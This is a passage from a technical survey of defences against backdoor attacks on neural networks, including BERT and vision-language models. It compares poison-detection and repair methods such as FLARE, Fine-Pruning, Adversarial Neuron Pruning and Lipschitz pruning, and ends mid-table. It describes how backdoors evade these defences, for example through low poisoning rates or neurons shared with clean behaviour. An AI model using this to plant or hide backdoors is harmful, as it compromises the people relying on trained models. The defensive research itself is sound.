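SCAn uses the second-to-last layer, as Activation Clustering does, and Beatrix uses one intermediate layer. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) questioned whether the layer just before the fully connected ones is always the best choice, and found that the difference between poisoned and clean samples tends to peak at one critical layer, which the defender can locate from the behaviour of clean samples. For text, *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) measured how well poisoned and clean samples separate in each of the twelve layers of BERT, a language model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Poisoned samples were distinguishable under all six attacks, but the best layer was not always the same.

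*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found similar variation in image models. It looked particularly at two attacks without a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, each poisoned sample gets the label of the class after its own. In an untargeted attack, it gets a random label, and the attacker only wants triggered inputs to be misclassified. In an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, poisoned samples were clearly separate from clean ones in early and middle layers, but much less so in deeper ones. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, most layers showed no clear separation.

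FLARE therefore combines the layers:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For every channel in every hidden layer, find the most unusual activation that each image produces.
3. Join these values into one long vector per image and reduce its dimensions.
4. Cluster the whole dataset at once, without sorting it by label.
5. If the clean images don't hold together as one group, drop the last layer and try again.
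6. Split the dataset into two groups and remove the more stable one.

For step 2, FLARE needs to compare activations across layers with very different scales. Most modern image models have batch normalisation layers, which store the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each channel. FLARE uses them to convert an activation $a$ to the height of a bell curve,

$$\hat a=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

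The formula in the paper omits the square on $a-\mu$, but the method's explanation requires it. If μ = 0 and σ = 1, an activation of 0 becomes 0.40, while 4 and −4 both become about 0.0001. The smallest value in a channel thus corresponds to its most unusual activation, whether very high or very low.

Step 5 is necessary because late layers separate the classes, which breaks the clean data into many groups. In one test, FLARE wrongly flagged 20% of clean samples without this step and none with it. In step 6, stability means the range of densities over which a group stays in one piece as the clustering algorithm requires its members to lie closer together. Hou and colleagues expect poison to be more stable because all the poisoned samples share features of the trigger. This rule needs neither trusted data nor an upper limit on the amount of poison.

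### How well FLARE works

In the main tests, 10% of the whole training set was poisoned. The table shows the range of results over several triggers on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Triggers tested | Poison found by Activation Clustering | Poison found by FLARE | Clean samples flagged by FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 8 | 0–99.9% | 98.1–100% | At most 0.02% |
| All-to-all | 7 | At most 0.04% | 95.8–100% | At most 0.27% |
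| Untargeted | 7 | At most 0.66% | 80.5–100% | At most 0.10% |

The lowest figure, 80.5%, was for an untargeted attack with the warping trigger. Removing the flagged samples and retraining reduced the success rates of the all-to-all attacks from 56–93% to 0.8–7.3%. One untargeted attack still caused errors on 64% of triggered images, but a network trained on clean data made even more errors on them because the trigger makes images hard to recognise.

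The figures for Activation Clustering may make clustering look weaker than it is. In the all-to-all tests, it flagged about 10% of the clean samples, roughly as many as one CIFAR-10 class contains, and accuracy after retraining fell by about ten percentage points. The version tested may have picked one class and deleted its clean group instead of the poisoned samples.

FLARE did worse in a later comparison than in its original evaluation. Hou and colleagues reported that it found nearly all the poison at poisoning rates from 2% to 10%, including when the trigger was hidden differently in each image. *SCR* tested what appears to be the same attack on the same dataset at a 5% rate, and found that FLARE caught 0.9% of the poison and flagged half of the clean images. On each of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, FLARE caught either at least 88% of the poison or at most 7%, which suggests that it sometimes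 splits the data in the wrong place or removes the wrong group.

One possible cause is a stability threshold that the defender must choose. The default of 0.02 worked in Hou and colleagues' tests, but FLARE flagged 34% of clean samples in one attack with a threshold of 0.04, and 41% in another with 0.05. A defender without trusted data would have trouble noticing the mistake.

### What a small trusted set adds

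*SCR* shows that the way a defender uses trusted images can matter a lot. For each suspect sample, its method finds the weighted mix of clean images from the same class whose representation is closest to the sample's, then subtracts that representation. This removes most ordinary variation but tends to leave the effect of a trigger. The method then looks for a class in which many of these remainders point in the same direction. The table gives the average share of poisoned samples found, followed by the share of clean samples wrongly flagged.

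| Method | Trusted images per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 30 | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |
| Beatrix | 30 | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| FLARE | 0 | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| *SCR* | 30 | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

SCAn and Beatrix were given as many trusted images as the new method but missed far more poison, so trusted data alone is not enough. On Tiny ImageNet, the new method found 99.8% of the poison when it subtracted a tailored mix of the clean images, but only 44.4% when it subtracted their plain average. These results come from the paper that introduces the new method, and they cover only attacks with a single target class. The method relies on there being a single target class when it chooses which classes are suspicious, so the all-to-all attacks that motivated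 FLARE remain an open problem for it.

The new method's detection rate levelled off at about 30 trusted images per class, or 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100. Checking 3,000 images by hand is a lot of work, and that number is 6% of the size of CIFAR-100's training set. SCAn was meant to avoid this growth by assuming that classes share the same variation, so that images from every class contribute to a single estimate.

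The methods also differ in running time. FLARE took 180 seconds to analyse CIFAR-10, on top of 1,365 seconds to train the network. Once Beatrix has its clean statistics, it can score an incoming input in about 35 microseconds. SCAn took 13.6 seconds per input because it refits the two groups for each one. At these rates, 4,000 inputs would take SCAn about 15 hours and Beatrix about 0.14 seconds.

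SCAn also needs about 50 triggered inputs before it can reliably detect others. Ma and colleagues object that an attacker could get past a login system dozens of times before being detected. Beatrix can flag the first triggered input, though it needs more to identify the target class. FLARE works on training data, so the dataset it examines must contain the poisoned samples.

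## Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs leave idle

Most of the methods so far search for poisoned training samples, but a company that pays an outside service to train its model may never see those samples. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed a repair for this case, in which the outside trainer is the attacker and the defender has only the finished network and a clean validation set that the attacker has not seen. The method remains a standard baseline, the third most common in the literature that Abad and colleagues surveyed.

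Fine-Pruning builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons in a road-sign network fired only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in networks for recognising faces and speech. They reasoned that a network has more neurons than its task requires, and that the backdoor uses some of the spare ones. If so, a defender can disable the backdoor without knowing the trigger by removing the neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs.

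### Pruning in order of clean activation

1. Run the clean validation inputs through the network and record the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Disable the channel with the lowest average.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on the validation set.
4. Disable the next lowest channel and measure again, until accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because pruning affects the network's behaviour more in later layers, where fewer neurons respond to each input.

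Suppose this layer has five channels, and the network starts with a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate of 99%. In each row, the last two columns show the results after removing that row's channel and all those above it.

| Channel | Average activation, clean inputs | Average activation, triggered inputs | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95% | 99% |
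| B | 0.1 | 4.0 | 95% | 3% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 93% | 3% |
| D | 1.9 | 1.8 | 84% | 2% |
| E | 2.6 | 2.5 | – | – |

The example follows the three phases that Liu and colleagues observed. Removing A changes nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate it. Removing B disables the backdoor without reducing accuracy. From C onwards, pruning removes channels that the network needs for its ordinary task. A defender who accepts an accuracy loss of up to four percentage points stops at D and keeps the version without A, B and C.

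The defender can't see the two columns that depend on the trigger, so they don't know that pruning B removed the backdoor. They have to keep pruning until accuracy drops and hope the backdoor is gone by then.

### Pruning alone on three networks

Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoored networks. The first recognised 1,283 people from video stills and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it classify each digit as the next one up. The third sorted US traffic signs into three types, and a Post-it note on a sign made it misclassify the sign as either of the other two types.

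The traffic-sign attack has no target class, so they measured its success as

$$1-\frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the two terms are the network's accuracy on signs with and without the note.

Pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. In each network, attack success fell sharply after between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels had been removed. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point, which supports the idea that these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

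### Why fine-tuning alone can leave the backdoor in place

A defender with clean data could simply continue training the network on it. Liu and colleagues explain why this can fail. Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the network's error. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and activation $a=\max(0,z)$, where $z=w\cdot x+b$. It passes its activation through an outgoing weight $u$ to a sum $s$ in the next layer. If $L$ is the error on an input, the gradients are

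$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\mathbf{1}[z>0]\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,a,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Both gradients are zero when the neuron is inactive.

The neuron from the first section, with weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5, is inactive for inputs of 1 and 2, so training on that example would not change its weights. If the neuron is inactive for every clean input, gradients from clean data will never change it. A trigger that produces inputs of 3 and 1 would still activate it after fine-tuning, as long as the earlier layers have not changed much.

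Fine-pruning therefore first prunes the neurons that fine-tuning can't change, then fine-tunes the network to recover the accuracy lost in pruning. The table shows the results for the same three networks.

| Network | Attack success: no defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy: no defence | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
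| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

The gradient explanation fits the speech and traffic-sign results but not the face results. Fine-tuning alone removed the sunglasses backdoor completely, even though Liu and colleagues had found neurons in the face network that responded to the sunglasses and stayed nearly silent on clean faces. Perhaps clean faces activated those neurons just enough for fine-tuning to change them, or changes in earlier layers stopped the sunglasses from activating them.

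The 28.8% for traffic signs means the repaired network still correctly classified about 62% of signs with a note. Some of the errors would occur without a backdoor, because a note makes a sign harder to recognise. In Gu and colleagues' tests, adding the yellow square lowered the accuracy of a backdoor-free road-sign network from 90.0% to 82.0%, an "attack success" of 9% by the same formula. The backdoor may therefore account for about 20 of the 28.8 percentage points.

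Fine-tuning takes more computation than pruning, which only requires running the network, but much less than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues' networks converged within minutes when fine-tuned on powerful processors, while fully training AlexNet, the type of network they used for speech, can take more than six days on a large dataset.

### When clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons

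Pruning alone fails when clean and backdoor behaviour share the same neurons. In the five-channel example, suppose B also responded to clean inputs, with an average activation of 2.2. The defender would then reach C and D before B, and would stop at D with the backdoor intact.

Liu and colleagues tested three networks of this kind. On the face network, pruning did not reduce attack success until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. On the traffic-sign network, attack success stayed high even as accuracy fell.

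Fine-pruning did much better:

| Network with shared neurons | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so fine-tuning can change their weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well in this case, but their speech results contradict this, since fine-tuning alone left attack success at 52%. That result is also hard to reconcile with the gradient explanation, under which fine-tuning should work best when clean inputs activate the backdoor's neurons.

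The Fine-Pruning paper offers no guarantee that the defense will work against every attack. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and nearby weights may perform well on clean data while still containing the backdoor. The paper suggests adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, because fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch, but the paper does not test how much noise a defender would need.

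Ordinary differences in training can also cause clean inputs and the backdoor to share neurons. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained a face network with the same sunglasses trigger but different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Clean faces also activated the backdoor's neurons, and fine-pruning reduced attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Garg co-authored the original method, so the failure probably wasn't due to misunderstanding it.

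Veldanda and Garg tested fine-pruning against nine kinds of attack. It brought attack success below 20% for only one, a clean-label attack on handwritten digits, where success fell to 14.7%. For a Post-it trigger on German road signs, it lowered attack success only from 99.8% to 99.7%. One face network had three triggers, each with its own target class. Fine-pruning disabled the sunglasses trigger completely but left a lipstick trigger working 52% of the time and a coloured-eyebrow trigger 82% of the time. Veldanda and Garg had searched for the training settings that made each attack most effective, so these backdoors may be harder to remove than typical ones.

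### Small gradients and small amounts of poison

Silent neurons only partly explain why fine-tuning fails. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the gradients in a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a faint image blended over the whole picture. They fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set, but attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients were very small for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, including those that had little to do with the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues argue that the gradients were small because the network already classified the clean images well, leaving little error to correct.

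They therefore changed how fine-tuning computes its gradients. Before each step, their method temporarily shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the error on clean images, with larger shifts for larger weights. It computes the gradient with the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. The neurons most closely tied to the backdoor received larger gradients than the others. Across ten attacks, the average attack success rate was 95.7% with no defence, 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 21.7% after fine-pruning and 2.5% after this modified fine-tuning.

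The average for fine-pruning combines very different results. Fine-pruning reduced attack success to below 1% for a simple patch and for a trigger that warps the image, but left it at 79% for a clean-label attack and 68% for another attack. Fine-tuning without pruning did better on those last two attacks, leaving success rates of 11% and 36%. Pruning first therefore doesn't always help, though Zhu and colleagues don't explain these two cases.

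The share of training data that is poisoned also matters. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that fine-tuning removed a patch backdoor from CIFAR-10 networks when at least 10% of the whole training set was poisoned. At 1%, fine-tuning lowered attack success only from 100% to 99.8%. In their plots of the representations for a blended trigger, triggered images clustered clearly apart from the target class at a 10% poisoning rate but mixed with it at 1%.

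Min and colleagues argue that when the groups are separate, a small change to the last layer can stop the network from giving triggered images the target label, but when the groups are mixed, the earlier layers must change too. To test this, they randomized the last layer's weights and trained only the earlier layers. For the patch at 1%, this reduced attack success to 3.2% but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 91.6%. A low poisoning rate therefore makes a backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning. It also makes poisoned samples harder to find in a dataset.

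### How much clean data the repair needs, and what it costs

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) varied the amount of clean data for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a patch trigger in 5% of the whole training set. Their version of fine-pruning disables 30% of the channels in most convolutional layers, whereas the original pruned only the last layer. They count a backdoor as removed if attack success is at most 5%. They also measured how much the same repair lowers accuracy in networks trained without poison.

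| Clean data, as a share of the training set | Backdoors removed by fine-pruning | Backdoors removed by fine-tuning | Accuracy lost by unpoisoned networks after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3.8 points |
| 5% | 9 of 9 | 1 of 10 | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 0.3 points |

Pruning helped most when clean data were scarce. With 1% clean data (500 images), fine-pruning removed nearly every backdoor, while fine-tuning removed none. Poisoned networks lost about as much accuracy as unpoisoned ones, for example 3.8 points with 1% clean data, so the loss comes from pruning and retraining on few images. Fine-pruning does not show whether a model had a backdoor, so a defender who applies it to every downloaded model will reduce the accuracy of the clean ones too.

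The settings also affect the comparison. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning with 5% clean data and a higher learning rate removed the backdoor from all eight networks but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Fine-pruning 20% of channels also removed all eight backdoors and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, but pruning 10% removed just three. Defenders can't measure attack success without the trigger, so they can't tell whether they have pruned enough to remove the backdoor.

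These results are for a patch, one of the easier triggers to remove. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a blended trigger on eight networks, using a public benchmark's versions of both methods, neither method reduced attack success to 5% on any network. Attack success averaged 87.5% after fine-tuning and 13% after fine-pruning. Later methods rank neurons by sensitivity instead of activation on clean inputs.

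Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning only on convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and warned that it might not carry over to other designs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, adapted fine-pruning to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The attacker had altered only the small module that connects the image encoder to the language model. Yang and colleagues compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean training, and found a few directions in the poisoned changes with almost no counterpart in the clean ones. Removing those directions reduced attack success to nearly zero. Fine-pruning left at least 93% of the squared size of the weight changes along them, so it barely changed the part of the weights on which the backdoor depended.

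## Pruning neurons that respond too strongly, and whether the repair lasts

Fine-Pruning removes channels that clean inputs leave idle, so it fails when clean inputs also activate the backdoor's channels. Later methods look for neurons that respond very strongly to the trigger. Some neurons must do so, because a trigger is often a small change to an image but has to change the network's output. A defender who has only the trained model can look for these neurons by slightly perturbing the network's weights or by calculating how much each channel can amplify its input.

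### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturbed the weights and biases of three CIFAR-10 networks. One was clean, one had a backdoor with a fixed trigger, and one had a backdoor whose trigger varied from image to image. They multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, searching for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ that caused the most errors on clean images.

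The backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one for a change of the same size. They assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target class, although none of the images carried a trigger.

A neuron that is normally inactive on clean inputs can explain this. The neuron from the first section has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5. For inputs of 1 and 1, its sum is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it is inactive. If the weights shrink by 40% and the bias grows by 40%, the sum becomes 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0.1, and the neuron fires. If this neuron is part of the backdoor, it now sends a weak version of the trigger's signal to later layers even when the image is clean. The search for the most harmful changes can find many such neurons at once, because activating them all pushes clean images towards the target class.

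To repair the network, the defender gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and looks for masks that keep the error low even under the worst disturbance:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the average error on the clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the $n$ neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor. The first term protects ordinary accuracy, and the second penalises neurons that do damage when disturbed. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The steps are:

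1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and pick small random values for δ and ξ.
3. Move each δ and ξ in the direction that increases the error, without leaving the allowed range.
4. Adjust the masks to reduce the combined error, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
6. Set the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 to zero, and leave all other neurons as they were.

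A pruned neuron keeps its bias, because Wu and Wang found that this harms clean accuracy less than removing the bias too. After pruning, the neuron in the example would output 0.5 for every input, so it could no longer indicate whether the trigger is present.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output and would cancel a change that multiplied the weights and the bias by the same factor. In these networks, Wu and Wang disturb and mask the normalisation layer's scale and shift instead.

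A small clean set is enough because the method learns only one mask per neuron, and the network in the main tests has just 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights. Wu and Wang tested the method against six attacks using 500 clean images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, with ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2. The table shows averages over the six attacks.

| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy lost |
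|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Attack success fell below 1% for every attack except a clean-label one, where it was 4.0%. The method never retrains the weights, so these results show that pruning alone can be enough when the defender picks the right neurons.

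The disturbance identifies those neurons. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without it (α = 1), no mask came close to zero. Pruning neurons starting with the lowest masks still removed the backdoor once about 5% of the neurons were gone, but clean accuracy began to fall at the same point, because neurons needed for the ordinary task were mixed in with the backdoor neurons.

A more thorough search for harmful changes can make the repair worse. In a test with a blended trigger and ε = 0.4, a search with one step per round left attack success at 0.5%, while a search with ten steps left it at 31.3%, even though the ten-step search pruned more neurons (296 instead of 233). Wu and Wang attribute this to large, well-chosen changes making too many neurons look sensitive, which hides the backdoor's neurons among them. With ε = 0.1, ten steps worked better than one, leaving attack success at 0.9%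 instead of 65.2%.

Wu and Wang describe the method as insensitive to its settings, and a wide range of values for α and ε did work with one step. But the defender cannot measure the attack success rate, which would reveal a bad choice. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack, which would mean planting a backdoor in a test network and checking which settings remove it. However, the best setting can change with the architecture. MobileNet-V2, a small network, needed ε = 0.2 because the masks did not converge with 0.4.

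### Channel Lipschitz pruning, which needs no data

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measure sensitivity from the weights alone. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. It is the largest factor by which the function can enlarge a difference between two inputs. For a neuron with weights 1 and −2, it is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or about 2.24. If the inputs move by a distance of 1, the neuron's sum can change by at most 2.24, and ReLU never enlarges a change.

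A channel deep in the network receives the picture through all the earlier layers. If $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the picture to channel $k$ of layer $l$, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\le \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $W_k^{(l)}$ contains the channel's own weights, $W^{(i)}$ contains all the weights of layer $i$, and $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender can compare channels by $c_k=\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$ alone. Computing this exactly for a convolution is slow. Zheng and colleagues instead arrange the channel's filter weights as a small matrix and use that matrix's stretching factor as an approximation.

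In each layer, they prune every channel for which

$$c_k>\mu+u\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's values and $u$ is a number that the defender chooses.

Suppose a layer has twelve channels with the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.84. With u = 3, the threshold is about 3.8, so the rule prunes only the last channel. With u = 5, the threshold is about 5.4 and the rule prunes nothing.

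Strong channels also raise the threshold meant to remove them. If this layer had a thirteenth channel with a value of 4.0, the threshold for u = 3 would rise to about 4.7, and both strong channels would stay. At most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie three standard deviations or more above the mean, by a general statistical inequality. So the rule can prune at most 51 of 512 channels with u = 3, and at most 19 with u = 5. The rule is therefore better suited to removing a backdoor that depends on a few extreme channels than one spread over many.

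The method needs the network's weights but no data, so a defender can use it without clean images, poisoned samples or a guess at the trigger. It never runs the network, and it took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. But a defender with no data cannot check the repaired model's accuracy and would have to trust the default setting.

### Checking the rule with trigger-activated change

To find out whether the channels with high values were the ones that served the backdoor, Zheng and colleagues defined a second quantity, the trigger-activated change. It is the average difference that the trigger makes to a channel's output:

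$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\big\|_2,$$

where $D$ is a set of test images and $T$ adds the trigger. If a channel has four positions and outputs 1, 0, 0, 0 for a clean image and 1, 0, 0, 6 for the same image with the trigger, the change for that image is 6.

Only someone who knows the trigger can compute this quantity, so it is a research tool and not a defence. Zheng and colleagues measured it in a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the others when the trigger appeared, and most of those channels also had unusually high Lipschitz bounds.

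### How well the data-free rule works

Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The other repairs used 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The table shows average attack success, then average clean accuracy.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% / 94.0% | 97.5% / 63.4% |
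| Fine-tuning | 36.1% / 92.5% | 55.9% / 58.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 39.3% / 90.8% | 47.2% / 59.0% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 18.2% / 92.5% | 17.6% / 60.9% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning, no data | 2.8% / 93.4% | 1.9% / 62.4% |

The comparison with Adversarial Neuron Pruning on CIFAR-10 may be unreliable. The method's average attack success rate comes largely from one all-to-all attack, which still succeeded 86.2% of the time. Wu and Wang had used the method to reduce the success rate of a different all-to-all attack to 0.9%. For three of the seven attacks, both figures for Adversarial Neuron Pruning also match those of another repair method to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. These issues do not affect the results for the data-free rule itself.

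The rule's one setting, u, matters more for some networks than for others. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. They recommend a value between 3 and 4 for most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. The clean-label attack left the narrowest range of workable values, probably because its channels stood out less.

### Later pruning rules

Two papers from 2024 propose improvements to these rules. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) compares the size of a filter's weights with the filter's importance for clean accuracy. Training usually shrinks weights that contribute little, so large filters should be important. A filter that serves the backdoor has extra weight, so it is larger than its contribution to clean accuracy would justify. The method first trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean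 images, which shrinks the clean filters and makes the backdoor filters easier to identify. It then learns which large filters the network can do without, protects the filters that clean accuracy depends on, and prunes 30 filters.

In tests with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, average attack success across seven common attacks was 3.5% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 4.1% after channel Lipschitz pruning and 1.2% after the new rule. Three other attacks, which act on the model's internal features or are designed with defences in mind, were much harder to remove, with averages of 39.5%, 61.8% and 10.7% respectively. The new rule was also less effective when fewer images were poisoned. With 250 poisoned images and a patch trigger, it left attack success at 10.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 85.8%. In an all-to-all attack with the same number of poisoned images, attack success was still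 44.4% after pruning.

Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, replace the fixed rule with trial and error. They represent a layer as a graph that links channels whose connections to the previous layer are similar. A program then prunes a few channels at a time and receives a reward when the backdoor weakens and clean accuracy holds. Measuring the backdoor requires a trigger, so the defender first reconstructs one from the model.

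Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, this method left average attack success at 1.3% using a reconstructed trigger and 0.6% using the true one. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left it at 2.5%, and channel Lipschitz pruning at 2.7%. The search took over six minutes, compared with one second for channel Lipschitz pruning, which is a lot of extra time for an improvement of about one percentage point. Most of the figures for older methods are identical in the two 2024 papers, so those figures do not count as independent tests.

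The paper's comparison of the removed channels helps explain Fine-Pruning's weak results. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network, Fine-Pruning removed 88 channels, none of them a likely backdoor channel. Channel Lipschitz pruning removed only 33, including several likely backdoor channels and some that the clean task needed.

A repair that works well on one group's backdoored networks may not work as well on another's. Xu and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning repair to backdoored networks from a public benchmark, BackdoorBench, and to networks they had backdoored themselves. After the repair, attack success averaged 1.5% on the benchmark's networks and 36.9% on their own.

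In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several leading repairs with different kinds of clean images and found that they worked much less well when the images came from a different source than the training data. They propose learning a transformation of the available images before using them for the repair. Channel Lipschitz pruning avoids this problem because it uses no images.

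### Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair that works on directions in representation space, rather than on individual neurons as pruning does. A trigger moves an input's representation from its true class towards the target class, so the defender fine-tunes the model on clean images and penalises movement in that direction.

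For each class, the defender computes a prototype $P_c$, which is roughly the average representation of the class's clean images. The direction to discourage for class $c$ is $V_c=P_t-P_c$, where $P_t$ is the prototype of the target class. With $f(x)$ as the representation of a clean image $x$ and $L_p=\|f(x)-P_c\|$ as its distance from its own prototype, the training loss is

$$L=L_o+\lambda\,\frac{\nabla L_p\cdot V_c}{\|\nabla L_p\|\,\|V_c\|},$$

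where $L_o$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla L_p$ points from the prototype to the image, so the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the image's deviation and the direction of the target class.

Suppose the prototypes for stop signs and the target class, speed limits, are at (0, 0) and (6, 0). A clean stop sign at (3, 4) deviates partly towards the speed limits, with a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6. A stop sign at (−3, 4) deviates away from them, and its cosine of −0.6 gives a lower loss. Training on many stop signs therefore makes their features drift less towards the target class. Amula and colleagues expect this to weaken the trigger as well, because they found that a real trigger shifts features in nearly the same direction in the last convolutional layers. The method does not require poisoned samples to form a separate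 group.

The defender needs a small set of clean data and the target class. Amula and colleagues infer the target with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign images to a given class, and repeats this for each class. If the target is uncertain, a variant of the defense treats each class as the target in turn. This variant also suits all-to-all attacks, and in a test on one such attack it reduced the success rate from 85.1% to 1.0%.

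Amula and colleagues tested semantic triggers, which are ordinary objects that belong in the scene. They trained networks to recognise ten celebrities and used sunglasses, a facial tattoo or a face mask as the trigger. The sunglasses were real and varied, the masks came from several photo filters, and the tattoo was always the same. The table shows attack success followed by clean accuracy. The third repair is Zhu and colleagues' modified fine-tuning, which computes gradients at shifted weights.

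| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Zhu and colleagues | Prototype-guided repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
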